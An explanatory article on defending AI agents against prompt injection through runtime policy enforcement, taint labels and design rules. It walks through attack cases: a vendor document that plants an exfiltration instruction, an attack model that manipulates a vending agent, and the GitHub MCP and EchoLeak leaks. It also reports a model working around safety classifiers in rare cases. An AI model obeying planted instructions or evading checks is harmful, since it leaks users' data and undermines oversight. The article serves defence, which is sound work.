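# Enforcing rules on AI agents at runtime: blocking outbound actions after untrusted input

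## The agents, the threat and the two rules

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. It can request actions, such as opening a file, searching the web or sending an email, and use the results to choose its next step. Much of what an agent reads, such as incoming mail, web pages and documents from other companies, comes from people its user has no particular reason to trust. These people can put instructions for the agent in what they write, and language models sometimes follow such instructions. One response is runtime enforcement, in which software outside the model checks each action the agent proposes against written rules just before the action takes effect, and blocks any that break one.

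Two rules deal with untrusted text. One forbids the agent from sending anything out of the system while such text may be influencing the agent. The other requires the text to go through a separate, isolated model before the agent uses the contents.

### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents share. An application sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a reply in plain language or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with particular arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The cycle continues until the model produces a final reply.

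The model can only request actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. It does this by producing text in a format that the application recognises as a request, which the application can then carry out or refuse. Runtime enforcement takes place after the model makes a request and before the application carries it out.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, separates retrieval tools, which bring information in, from execution tools, which change something in the environment. An outbound action is one whose effect leaves the system, such as an email, a web request, an upload or a payment. Retrieval can also be outbound. Costa and colleagues point out that a web search can have effects that outsiders observe, if only in a website's visitor statistics.

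An agent's capabilities are the actions it is able and authorised to take at a given moment. (Older security writing uses the word more narrowly. In the glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a capability is an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access a named object.)

The weakness comes from how the conversation reaches the model. Each message has a role: *system* for the developer's guidance, *user* for the request, *assistant* for the model's own output and *tool* for the results of tool calls. Before each query, the application joins all the messages into a single string. Markers in the string show where each part came from, but the model processes the developer's guidance, the user's request and a stranger's document as one sequence of text. Nothing in the format forces the model to treat the document only as material to work on, so it may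 follow instructions written there.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent will read. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only to something the agent will retrieve. Kim and colleagues list real-world cases in which prompt injection gave attackers access to private code repositories, and others in which sensitive data leaked through malicious attachments and email forwarding.

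### One email tool, two histories

A small example from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, contains most of the problem. A user wants a summary of an outside vendor's document, sent to the user by email. The run then goes as follows:

1. The user sends the request.
2. The agent calls a file-reading tool on the vendor's document.
3. The tool returns the document, which includes a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address.
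4. The agent calls the same tool on a confidential internal file.
5. The tool returns the file's contents.
6. The agent requests an email to an outside recipient.

The user wanted the agent to use the email tool. If the agent had written its summary after step 3 and emailed it to the user, nobody would have objected. At step 6, the agent calls the same tool, again with a recipient and a body, but this time the result is a leak. A check based only on the tool's name cannot distinguish the two calls. A list of approved recipients would catch this email, but it would be of little help for an agent that routinely writes to new outside addresses.

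The harmless email differs from the harmful one in its provenance, the record of which earlier inputs and events may have influenced an action. Palumbo and colleagues do not try to determine why the model asked to send the email at step 6. They count the vendor's document and the confidential file as possible influences because the agent had received both before it made the request. A rule that relies on provenance can therefore stop the email even if no person or program has recognised the planted sentence as an attack. The same rule will also stop some emails that no attacker influenced.

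Rules of this kind depend on assumptions about the attacker. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the developer's configuration and the tool descriptions. They assume that the attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. These assumptions do not cover some known attacks, such as the tool poisoning described by Kim and colleagues, in which the malicious text is in the name or description of a third-party tool, which Costa and colleagues assume to be safe.

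Kim and colleagues also describe attacks that contain no instructions. An attacker may supply a false value for a payment, and an agent that uses it will pay the wrong person while doing what its user asked. Taint, the mark that the next rules use, covers both this case and planted instructions because it depends on where the data came from, not on what it contains.

### Taint and labels

Taint is a mark on a piece of data, or on everything the agent currently has in view, recording that untrusted input may have influenced it. A label is the general form of such a mark. In the scheme that Costa and colleagues use, a label has two parts: whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and whether it is public or confidential. The parts are independent of each other, which gives four combinations. The pieces of the vendor example fall into them like this:

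| | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The user's request for a summary | The internal file |
| Untrusted | The vendor's document | An email the agent drafts after reading both |

The lower right-hand cell shows how labels combine. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data together is untrusted, and anything derived from public and confidential data together is confidential. In symbols, write T for trusted, U for untrusted, L for public (low confidentiality) and H for confidential (high). The two parts have the orders T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, where data may move to the right without special permission but not to the left. The join, written ⊔, takes the more restrictive value in each part. The internal file has the label (T, H) and the vendor's document has (U, L), so an email drawing on both gets

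(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

The same method can make the finer distinctions that real organisations need. Costa and colleagues let a confidentiality label be the set of people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. A trust label is instead the set of people who may have written the data. Combining two documents merges their sets, because anyone in either set could have contributed to the result.

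Nobody can reliably trace which inputs a language model's output was derived from, the way one can follow a value from variable to variable in an ordinary program. Costa and colleagues therefore take a cautious approach in their basic design and give everything the model produces the combined label of everything in the conversation it was shown. Once the vendor's document enters the conversation, every later tool call is untrusted, including calls that have nothing to do with the vendor. If this continues for long enough, restrictive labels cover so much that the agent can do little useful work, a problem called label creep. The remedy is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat some untrusted data as trusted for a stated use, but mistakes in that decision are an obvious risk.

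### Permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations

Labels describe data, and by themselves they stop nothing. For that one needs rules, and a rule can do more than allow or forbid. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, build on deontic logic, the logic of what agents may and must do, and use four kinds of rule:

- A permission allows an action. Any agent may read a public document.
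- A prohibition forbids one. No agent may delete a user record.
- An obligation requires one. An agent that installs software on a company machine must notify the head of information security.
- A dispensation releases an agent from an obligation under stated conditions. A payments agent that would normally have to report a large transaction to the US financial authorities need not do so if the other party is on the legal list of exempt persons.

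An exception to a prohibition is easily confused with a dispensation, which removes a duty. Joshi and colleagues' payments agent may not make a high-value payment unless it presents an approval from the company's treasury. The approval activates a permission that takes priority over the prohibition. It doesn't remove any duty, and in this example it adds one, because the approved payment must be reported.

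### What each rule does to the vendor example

The strict taint rule forbids all outbound actions while the agent's context is tainted. This blocks every action in the lower row of the table above. Costa and colleagues use a version that covers all "consequential" tool calls and allows a call only if the choice of tool and every argument are trusted. In the vendor example, the context becomes tainted at step 3. Steps 4 and 5 go ahead, since reading an internal file sends nothing out, and the rule stops the email at step 6. It would also have stopped the summary that the user asked for. The agent could not do the task as the user set it, though it could still show the summary on the user's screen if the rule does not count a reply to the user as outbound.

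The toxic-flow rule is narrower. It forbids only outbound actions that both untrusted input and sensitive data have influenced, which is the lower right-hand cell. Palumbo and colleagues use it as their main example and apply it to messages sent to external recipients. The rule allows an agent to mail the summary straight after step 3, because nothing confidential has entered the run. It blocks step 6, because untrusted input and sensitive data have both influenced that action. The order of events therefore matters. If the agent reads the confidential file first, the rule blocks it from mailing the summary to an outside address, even if the summary contains nothing from the file.

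The toxic-flow rule lets more work through than the strict taint rule, but because it protects only secrets, it also allows some attacks that the strict rule would stop. For example, a planted instruction may tell the agent to pay a false invoice or send an abusive message to a customer, and neither action necessarily involves confidential data.

A confidentiality rule alone would stop step 6 by keeping the internal file from going to outsiders, but it would also stop a user from deliberately sending a confidential contract to an outside lawyer. Costa and colleagues observe that when confidential data leaves in a wholly trusted context, one can assume that somebody intended it. Both taint rules allow such a release.

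The routing rule is an obligation, and it takes effect earlier. Before the agent uses the substance of any untrusted content, it must pass that content through a quarantined model, a second model that has no tools and returns restricted output. At step 3, the vendor's document would go to the quarantined model and never reach the planning model, which chooses the tool calls. The quarantined model would write the summary, and the planning model would send it on by reference, without reading it. Nothing would then trigger steps 4 to 6, because the planted instruction would have reached only a model that cannot act on it.

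The summary is still untrusted, and the attacker may have distorted it. This may be tolerable in a summary that a person will read, but not in an account number that the agent will use for a payment, because isolating the text doesn't correct the number. Costa and colleagues therefore combine routing with a prohibition that applies separately to each part of a call. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient must come from a trusted context, but the body may be untrusted. This combination lets the user get the emailed summary, which the strict taint rule alone would have blocked.

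### Older ideas behind the rules

Little of this machinery is new. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, considered computers shared by people with different security clearances. The usual defences kept outsiders off the machine but did nothing to stop a malicious user who was allowed on it. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The second of these conditions is now called complete mediation. In systems for agents, a policy engine evaluates the rules, and the reference monitor intercepts each proposed action and enforces the engine's decision.

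The way labels combine comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). She showed that, under a few mild assumptions, security classes form a lattice, a structure in which any two classes have a single least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. Her examples concern secrecy, but the same mathematics applies to trust with the order reversed. Denning also identified that information can flow implicitly, through a choice, which is still a problem for these systems. If a program sets *b* to zero only when *a* is zero, someone who sees *b* may learn about *a*, even though the program never copied *a* into *b*. An agent leaks information in the same way if it sends one of two harmless messages depending on what a secret file contains.

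Taint tracking was later built into everyday software. The programming language Perl has a taint mode that is close to the strict taint rule. Data from outside the program may not affect anything else outside it, at least by accident, although the program may still open files for reading. A programmer clears the taint by matching the data against a pattern of acceptable characters, which is a form of endorsement. According to the manual, the mechanism is "intended to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought". It also assumes that the programmer is honest and only the input is suspect. That assumption holds less well for an agent, because the model chooses its next step after reading the suspect input.

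On phones, the concern was secrecy. In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) modified Android to label private data at its source, such as the location sensor or the address book, and to follow the labels through variables, files and messages between apps. When labelled data reached a sink, usually the network, the system logged the data, the app that sent it and its destination. Of the 30 popular apps they tested in 2010, 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers. TaintDroid reported these flows without blocking them, and its designers acknowledged that an app could evade it through implicit flows of the kind Denning described.

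### Where the positions part

There are four main positions on what agents need. Some people would rely on careful developers, who give the agent few dangerous tools and require the user to confirm risky steps, and on well-trained models, which ignore planted instructions. Palumbo and colleagues would enforce prohibitions outside the model, which they assume may attempt anything. Joshi and colleagues would also enforce rules outside the model, but they think organisations need more than rules that only allow or deny. They want obligations, dispensations and explicit priorities between rules. Costa and colleagues put more weight on keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. A single system could combine the last three approaches.

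The disagreement is partly about whether training can make models reliable enough against attackers who adapt to each new defence. Much of the rest is practical. A rule that blocks every attack may also block a large part of the work that people bought the agent to do, and that share can be measured. A reference monitor can only block actions that pass through it, and an agent with a browser or a command line has many ways to reach the outside world. Enforcement also depends on who writes the rules and assigns the labels. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy faithfully expresses what the user wants and that the recorded facts are accurate. If someone has labelled the confidential file as public, the toxic-flow rule will allow step 6.

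## The case for relying on developers and on the model

To run a policy engine well, somebody has to label the data, write the rules and handle complaints when a rule blocks a legitimate action. Developers who would rather do without one have two defences that take less work. They can design the agent so that a planted instruction can do little harm, and they can choose a model that seldom follows such instructions.

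### Leaving out one of three conditions

The best-known design rule comes from a blog post. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together allow an attacker to steal a user's data:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent reads content that an attacker could have written.
- The agent can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry data out.

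Willison, the software developer who coined the term *prompt injection*, tells users to avoid combining all three conditions. He knows of no fully reliable way to stop a language model from following instructions in what it reads, so he advises limiting the damage that following them can do. If any one condition is missing, the theft fails because there is nothing to steal, the attacker can't give the model instructions, or the data can't leave.

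The conditions are easy to meet by accident. An email tool meets the first two, since an inbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Many tools meet the third, including any that can make a web request. Willison worries in particular about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools from different suppliers. It encourages users to combine tools themselves, and no supplier can protect them from an unsafe combination.

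In October 2025 the company that runs Facebook adapted the idea for developers. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file or a booking, so the third property covers sabotage as well as leaks. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to validate them. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

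Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent the theft in any of three ways. The assistant can be limited to mail from trusted senders, so that it never reads the instruction. It can run in a test environment that holds no real data. Or it can read everything but need a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. The developer chooses based on which capability users can most easily do without.

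The same reasoning leads to different designs for other agents. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds personal details asks the user to confirm each booking or payment. A research assistant that visits any website runs in an isolated browser with no saved logins. A coding agent that changes a company's live systems without asking permission may read only material from approved authors.

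Developers like rules of this kind because they are easy to understand and take little work to apply. A developer can check a design against three conditions before writing any code, and does not need to label data or work out which inputs influenced an action. Where a developer satisfies the rule by leaving a tool out, the protection does not depend on the model, because an agent with no means of sending data cannot leak it, whatever text it reads.

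The trifecta and the toxic-flow rule concern the same combination, but Willison's advice on the trifecta depends on what an agent could do, while the toxic-flow rule depends on what the agent has read so far. For example, an agent that reads customers' mail, looks up account records and sends replies needs supervision in every session under the Rule of Two. The toxic-flow rule lets it work alone until a session contains both a stranger's message and a confidential record.

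Meta does allow something closer to a runtime rule. An agent may start a session by browsing the web and later open internal systems, as long as it loses the ability to communicate when it does. Meta also suggests that tools could declare which properties they have, so that a call succeeds, fails or requires approval according to the developer's policy, in which case software would enforce the Rule of Two.

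Meta acknowledges that the rule does not deal with an agent's mistakes or with false information in the agent's replies. Meta also notes that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background.

### Trusting the model's judgment

If a supplier's letter contained an order to forward the company's files, a human assistant would ignore the order. Developers try to get the same behaviour from models. The easiest method is to write a rule into the system prompt, for example that the model must never take instructions from a document. Willison objects that an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so nobody can be confident that the rule will work every time.

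Developers can go further by training models against automated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that the company built to attack its other models. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a real failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still complete their original tasks. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against GPT-Red, failed on a test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as its leading model of four months earlier.

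Another option is to have a second model review what goes into the agent and what comes out. Anthropic does this in auto mode, now the default setting of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its report on testing before release, describes two layers. Probes inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each missed one attack in ten, and their errors were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But the errors may be related, because both layers use machine learning and a text that misleads one may help to mislead the other.

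The best argument for relying on judgment is that a model can take into account what the user wanted, whereas taint labels show only where data came from. Suppose a stranger writes to ask about a delivery, and the user tells the agent to answer. The strict taint rule blocks the answer because the agent has read the stranger's message. A model reviewing the proposed email can identify it as a short reply about a delivery, which is what the user asked for.

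A model may also recognise harm that breaks no data-flow rule. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine run by an AI agent, which Andon Labs had built. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a $100 item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. None of these actions leaked a secret, so the toxic-flow rule might not have blocked them. A model with good judgment could have refused all three requests, though the model running the machine evidently did not.

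Some harm involves no attacker. An agent may misread a trusted request and delete the wrong files, and no taint rule will prevent that. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given.

A model that shows good judgment in one respect may not show it in another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every injection test Anthropic reported. But in tests of coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. And when Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying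 to finish the user's task.

### Test results from 2026

The strongest evidence for trusting models is how much their test results have improved. The Fable 5.1 system card, from September 2026, reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people wrote prompt injections, and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. The 37 scenarios cover coding, using other tools and operating a computer through its screen. In each one, the attacker wants the agent to do something irreversible, such as leak private data or make a payment.

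The figures below give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the extra protections against injection that Anthropic uses in its products. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

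Earlier models did much worse. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the figure rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. VentureBeat also reported Anthropic's May figures for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, in which 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The tests used different attacks and settings, so their results are not directly comparable, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

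OpenAI's published scores are harder to compare. The news item *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% for resisting direct attacks and 97.13% for resisting indirect ones, which reach the agent through material it retrieves. Only indirect attacks matter for the two taint rules.

A low rate for one attempt may still be too high if attackers can try often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

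1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs with Fable 5.1, so *p* is about 0.0007. For 15 attempts the formula gives 1.0%, which matches the table. For 1,000 attempts it gives about 50%. This is only a rough estimate because attempts are not really independent. A text that fails against a model once will probably fail again, and most of the successes came from tasks in which the agent operated a screen. But Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes.

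Whether a model resists attacks well enough depends on what the agent can do. Willison remarks that in web security, a product that stops 95% of attacks has failed. Fable 5.1 does far better than that, and a user might reasonably accept the remaining risk for an agent that drafts replies. The same risk may be unacceptable for an agent that makes large payments, because a single successful attack could lose a lot of money.

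### Attackers who adapt

Benchmark results also depend on who wrote the attacks and when. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and revise their attack until it works. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that test an attack text and use the result to improve it. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

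| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | The prompt marks the trusted text or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
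| MELON | The agent runs a second time without the user's request, and software compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a fixed set of known attacks, the two prompting methods had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Training on a fixed collection of attacks had not prepared the model for others. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector that flagged them would also have flagged a lot of harmless mail. Human attackers, taken together, eventually succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases on the subset where the researchers compared the two directly.

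These results make the 2026 figures less reassuring. Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed set of attacks that people wrote against other models in competitions. Anthropic reports scores only for models that were not targets in those competitions, because models usually do worse on attacks fitted to them. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would do if 500 people tried to defeat it. Changes in the test matter too. Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts in July, according to The Decoder, and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had enlarged the set and Anthropic had changed some of the test conditions.

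A reasonable reply is that Nasr and colleagues tested defences on models that are now more than a year old, and gave the automated attacks ample computing power and, against the detectors, a score after each try. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits gets much less feedback, although the human participants did succeed with limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues also note that training against newly generated attacks, instead of a fixed list, has worked in image recognition. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follows this approach. In image recognition, the gain held only for the kinds of attack that the training had searched.

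OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists training against injection alongside a sandbox for the agent and configurable limits on its network access. The sandbox and network limits apply regardless of the model's output. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated was an enforced rule about where data may go, so their results do not show how well such rules withstand attacks.

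### A forgotten check

Design rules have a different weakness. A developer may apply them with care at the start, but other people will go on adding tools. Suppose a team has decided to follow the strict taint rule and puts a check into each of the agent's three outbound tools:

```
def send_email(to, body):
    if context.tainted: return "blocked"
    mail.send(to, body)

def upload_file(site, file):
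    if context.tainted: return "blocked"
    web.upload(site, file)

def make_payment(payee, amount):
    if context.tainted: return "blocked"
    bank.pay(payee, amount)

# added four months later by a different developer
def create_meeting(guests, time, notes):
    calendar.add(guests, time, notes)
```

Creating a meeting with the last function is an outbound action, because the calendar service emails the notes to every guest, but the new developer thinks of the function as a calendar tool. If the agent has read the vendor's document from the earlier example and then the confidential file, the first three functions won't run, but the fourth will send the file's contents to anyone the agent lists as a guest. A test of the first three tools would find nothing wrong, because their checks still work.

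Careful people make this kind of mistake because they have to remember the rule every time. If a team remembers the check 99 times out of 100 and writes 50 outbound tools, the chance that every tool has the check is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

The alternative is to write the rule once, at the dispatch point, the place in the application's code that runs every tool call:

```
INTERNAL = {"read_file", "search_notes", "save_draft"}

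def dispatch(call):
    if context.tainted and call.tool not in INTERNAL:
        return "blocked"
    result = run(call)
    if not trusted(result.source):
        context.tainted = True
    return result
```

The individual tools now contain no checks. When somebody adds `create_meeting`, the dispatcher blocks it in a tainted context because it is not on the list of internal tools. Forgetting to classify a new tool causes an inconvenience instead of a leak, because the developer will soon find that it doesn't work after the agent has read outside mail and will have to decide whether it belongs on the list.

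This depends on the list naming the safe tools. If it named the outbound tools instead, a developer who forgot to add `create_meeting` would leave the same gap as before. A central rule also doesn't correct a wrong decision, such as putting the calendar tool on the internal list. But it reduces the number of places where the team has to get the rule right, and it gives reviewers a single short function to read.

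A rule in the system prompt covers new tools automatically, because the model reads it before every choice, but the model may not follow it. The dispatcher runs the same test on every call, and the wording of the vendor's document can't change the result.

### Two leaks from 2025

Real products have combined the dangerous conditions, and nobody stopped them. One example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. As Willison describes it, the server let an agent read public issues (reports that anyone can file), access private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) in a way that exposed private data. An attacker could therefore file an issue telling the agent to fetch private data, then receive that data in a pull request, all through the same server.

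As in the vendor example, the danger came from the sequence of calls, not from any single call. A toxic-flow rule at the dispatch point could have blocked the pull request if someone had labelled public issues as untrusted, private repositories as sensitive and pull requests as outbound.

The other case, which researchers named EchoLeak, involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents and mail. Cross reports that an indirect injection could extract data without any action by the user. A design that relies on users to notice something odd or decline a suspicious step gives no protection against such an attack. Microsoft is also an experienced developer, which suggests that care and resources are not always enough.

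Willison lists 14 other products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, in which researchers reported similar weaknesses between April 2023 and February 2025. The suppliers fixed almost all of these weaknesses promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave rather than relying on the model to refuse.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how often deployed agents combine the three conditions. Willison's index, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, is one commentator's record of the subject, not a count. Such lists include only weaknesses that somebody found and reported, so they omit untested agents and those whose developers followed the design rules successfully.

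## The case for enforcing prohibitions outside the model

A dispatcher puts the check in one place in the application's code. Supporters of external enforcement want to separate the check from the agent altogether. In their designs, a policy engine running as a separate program decides whether to allow each proposed action. The model can propose any action, but nothing it writes can change the rules or skip the decision.

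Palumbo and colleagues built a system of this kind called FORGE (PCAS in an earlier version of the paper). They assume that the model may attempt anything. FORGE intercepts each action and checks it against the rules and a record of earlier events.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues for enforcement outside the model by considering the paths, or sequences of steps, an agent can take. An instruction in the system prompt makes bad paths less likely but doesn't make any of them impossible. Checks that run inside the agent's own process can't be fully relied on either, because an agent that can write and run code could in principle write code that bypasses them. Kaptein and colleagues value human approval, but they point out that some mechanism still has to decide when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer.

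An outside engine is also easier to audit. Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same verdict and an auditor can reproduce any past decision. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, argues that the approach will only scale if people can reason about policies more easily than about the agent's behaviour. A reviewer can read a five-line rule and work out what it blocks, which nobody can do for a language model. The agent itself remains unpredictable, though, so the same task may pass one day and trigger a rule the next because the agent took a different path.

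### Why the call alone is not enough

Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path so far, s\* is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is a record that the engine keeps across all of an organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy, which is 0 or 1 for most rules. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of action, for example in a rule on whether this agent may send email at all.

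A rule of that kind cannot express a taint prohibition. Suppose an agent proposes an email with the same text and recipient in two runs, but has read only the user's request in the first run and has also read the vendor's document in the second. The strict taint rule must allow the first email and block the second. But a rule that depends only on the agent and the call receives identical inputs in both runs, so it must give the same result for both emails, which will be wrong for one of them.

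The remedy is to supply the missing information along with the call. Kaptein and colleagues note that an engine seldom needs to re-examine the whole path, because it can keep a few values for each task and update them after every step. For the strict taint rule, a single bit is enough:

tᵢ₊₁ = tᵢ ∨ uᵢ₊₁,

where *t* records whether the context is tainted, *u* is 1 if the latest step returned untrusted data, and ∨ means "or". Once *t* becomes 1 it stays at 1. The toxic-flow rule needs a second bit that records in the same way whether the agent has received sensitive data. Given these bits, even a language with no memory can return the right verdict. The protection then depends on the software that sets them.

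Several well-known policy languages, including AWS's Cedar, evaluate one call at a time. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar returns the same decision for the same request, whatever happened before it. This makes Cedar policies easy to audit and allows automated reasoning tools to analyse what a set of policies permits. Palumbo and colleagues group Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, with Cedar because both base decisions mainly on identity, group membership and resource attributes. They describe Progent, a research system for agents, as controlling privileges call by call.

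Until recently, access control could usually treat each action as independent, because conventional applications enforced the order of actions in their own program logic, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article. An agent chooses the order while it runs, so something other than the application's own logic has to check it.

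Some rules depend on more than one agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution that must keep its advisers' confidential deal data away from its traders. An advisory agent opens the deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent has acted within its permissions, but together they may have broken that separation. The engine can detect this only if its shared record Σ includes which agent has opened which data.

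Their framework also allows scores between 0 and 1. For example, one rule scores an external message by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched by the highest level that exists. The engine combines the scores of all its rules as

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ),

so scores of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the organisation decides at what value to block the action or ask a person. The difficulty is that the formula assumes the violations are independent, and nothing shows that touching a file at level 2 of 4 makes a violation 50% likely. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and its authors list calibrating the risk as an open problem. They also expect most policies that organisations need to be plain yes-or-no rules.

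### Rules about past events

Other languages let a rule refer to what the agent has already done. Palumbo and colleagues credit two earlier systems with rules over traces, which are ordered records of an agent's steps. The first, Invariant Guardrails from the company Invariant Labs, is also the source of their toxic-flow policy. The second is AgentSpec, a research language from 2025. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger that names the kind of event that starts the check, a check that lists conditions, and an enforcement part that specifies what to do if they hold. For the strict taint rule, the trigger would be an outbound call, the check would look for untrusted data earlier in the run, and the enforcement would be to block the call. Keeping enforcement separate from the check is useful when an organisation would sometimes rather ask the user than block the call. It doesn't solve the problem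 of the missing history, because a check can only use information that the system has recorded.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds event history to Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but a Dogwood rule can include a condition about earlier events in the same session. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the engine records a *request* event when it authorises a call, a *response* when the tool succeeds, and an *error* when it denies the call or the tool fails.

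One of AWS's worked examples makes two actions mutually exclusive, so that whichever runs first blocks the other. Half of that pattern comes close to a taint rule. Adapted to the vendor example and simplified, it would be:

```
forbid send_email
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h  read_vendor_file::request
}
```

This rule blocks the email if the agent asked for the vendor's file in the previous 24 hours. Adding a second condition, that the agent also asked for the confidential file, would make it a toxic-flow rule.

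Before Cedar decides, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the event history and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field. Cedar still has no memory. Dogwood therefore implements the remedy described above, in which another component supplies the state.

A rule of this kind can miss taint that is still there. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives 24 hours as the longest window for any condition, but a long-running agent may still have a planted instruction in its conversation after that, and the instruction can still do harm. The history is also kept per session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. Doing so would also clear the record of taint, even if the application carried the old conversation into the new session. An operator can clear the record by accident,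 because changing a temporal policy ends the open sessions and the next one starts with an empty history.

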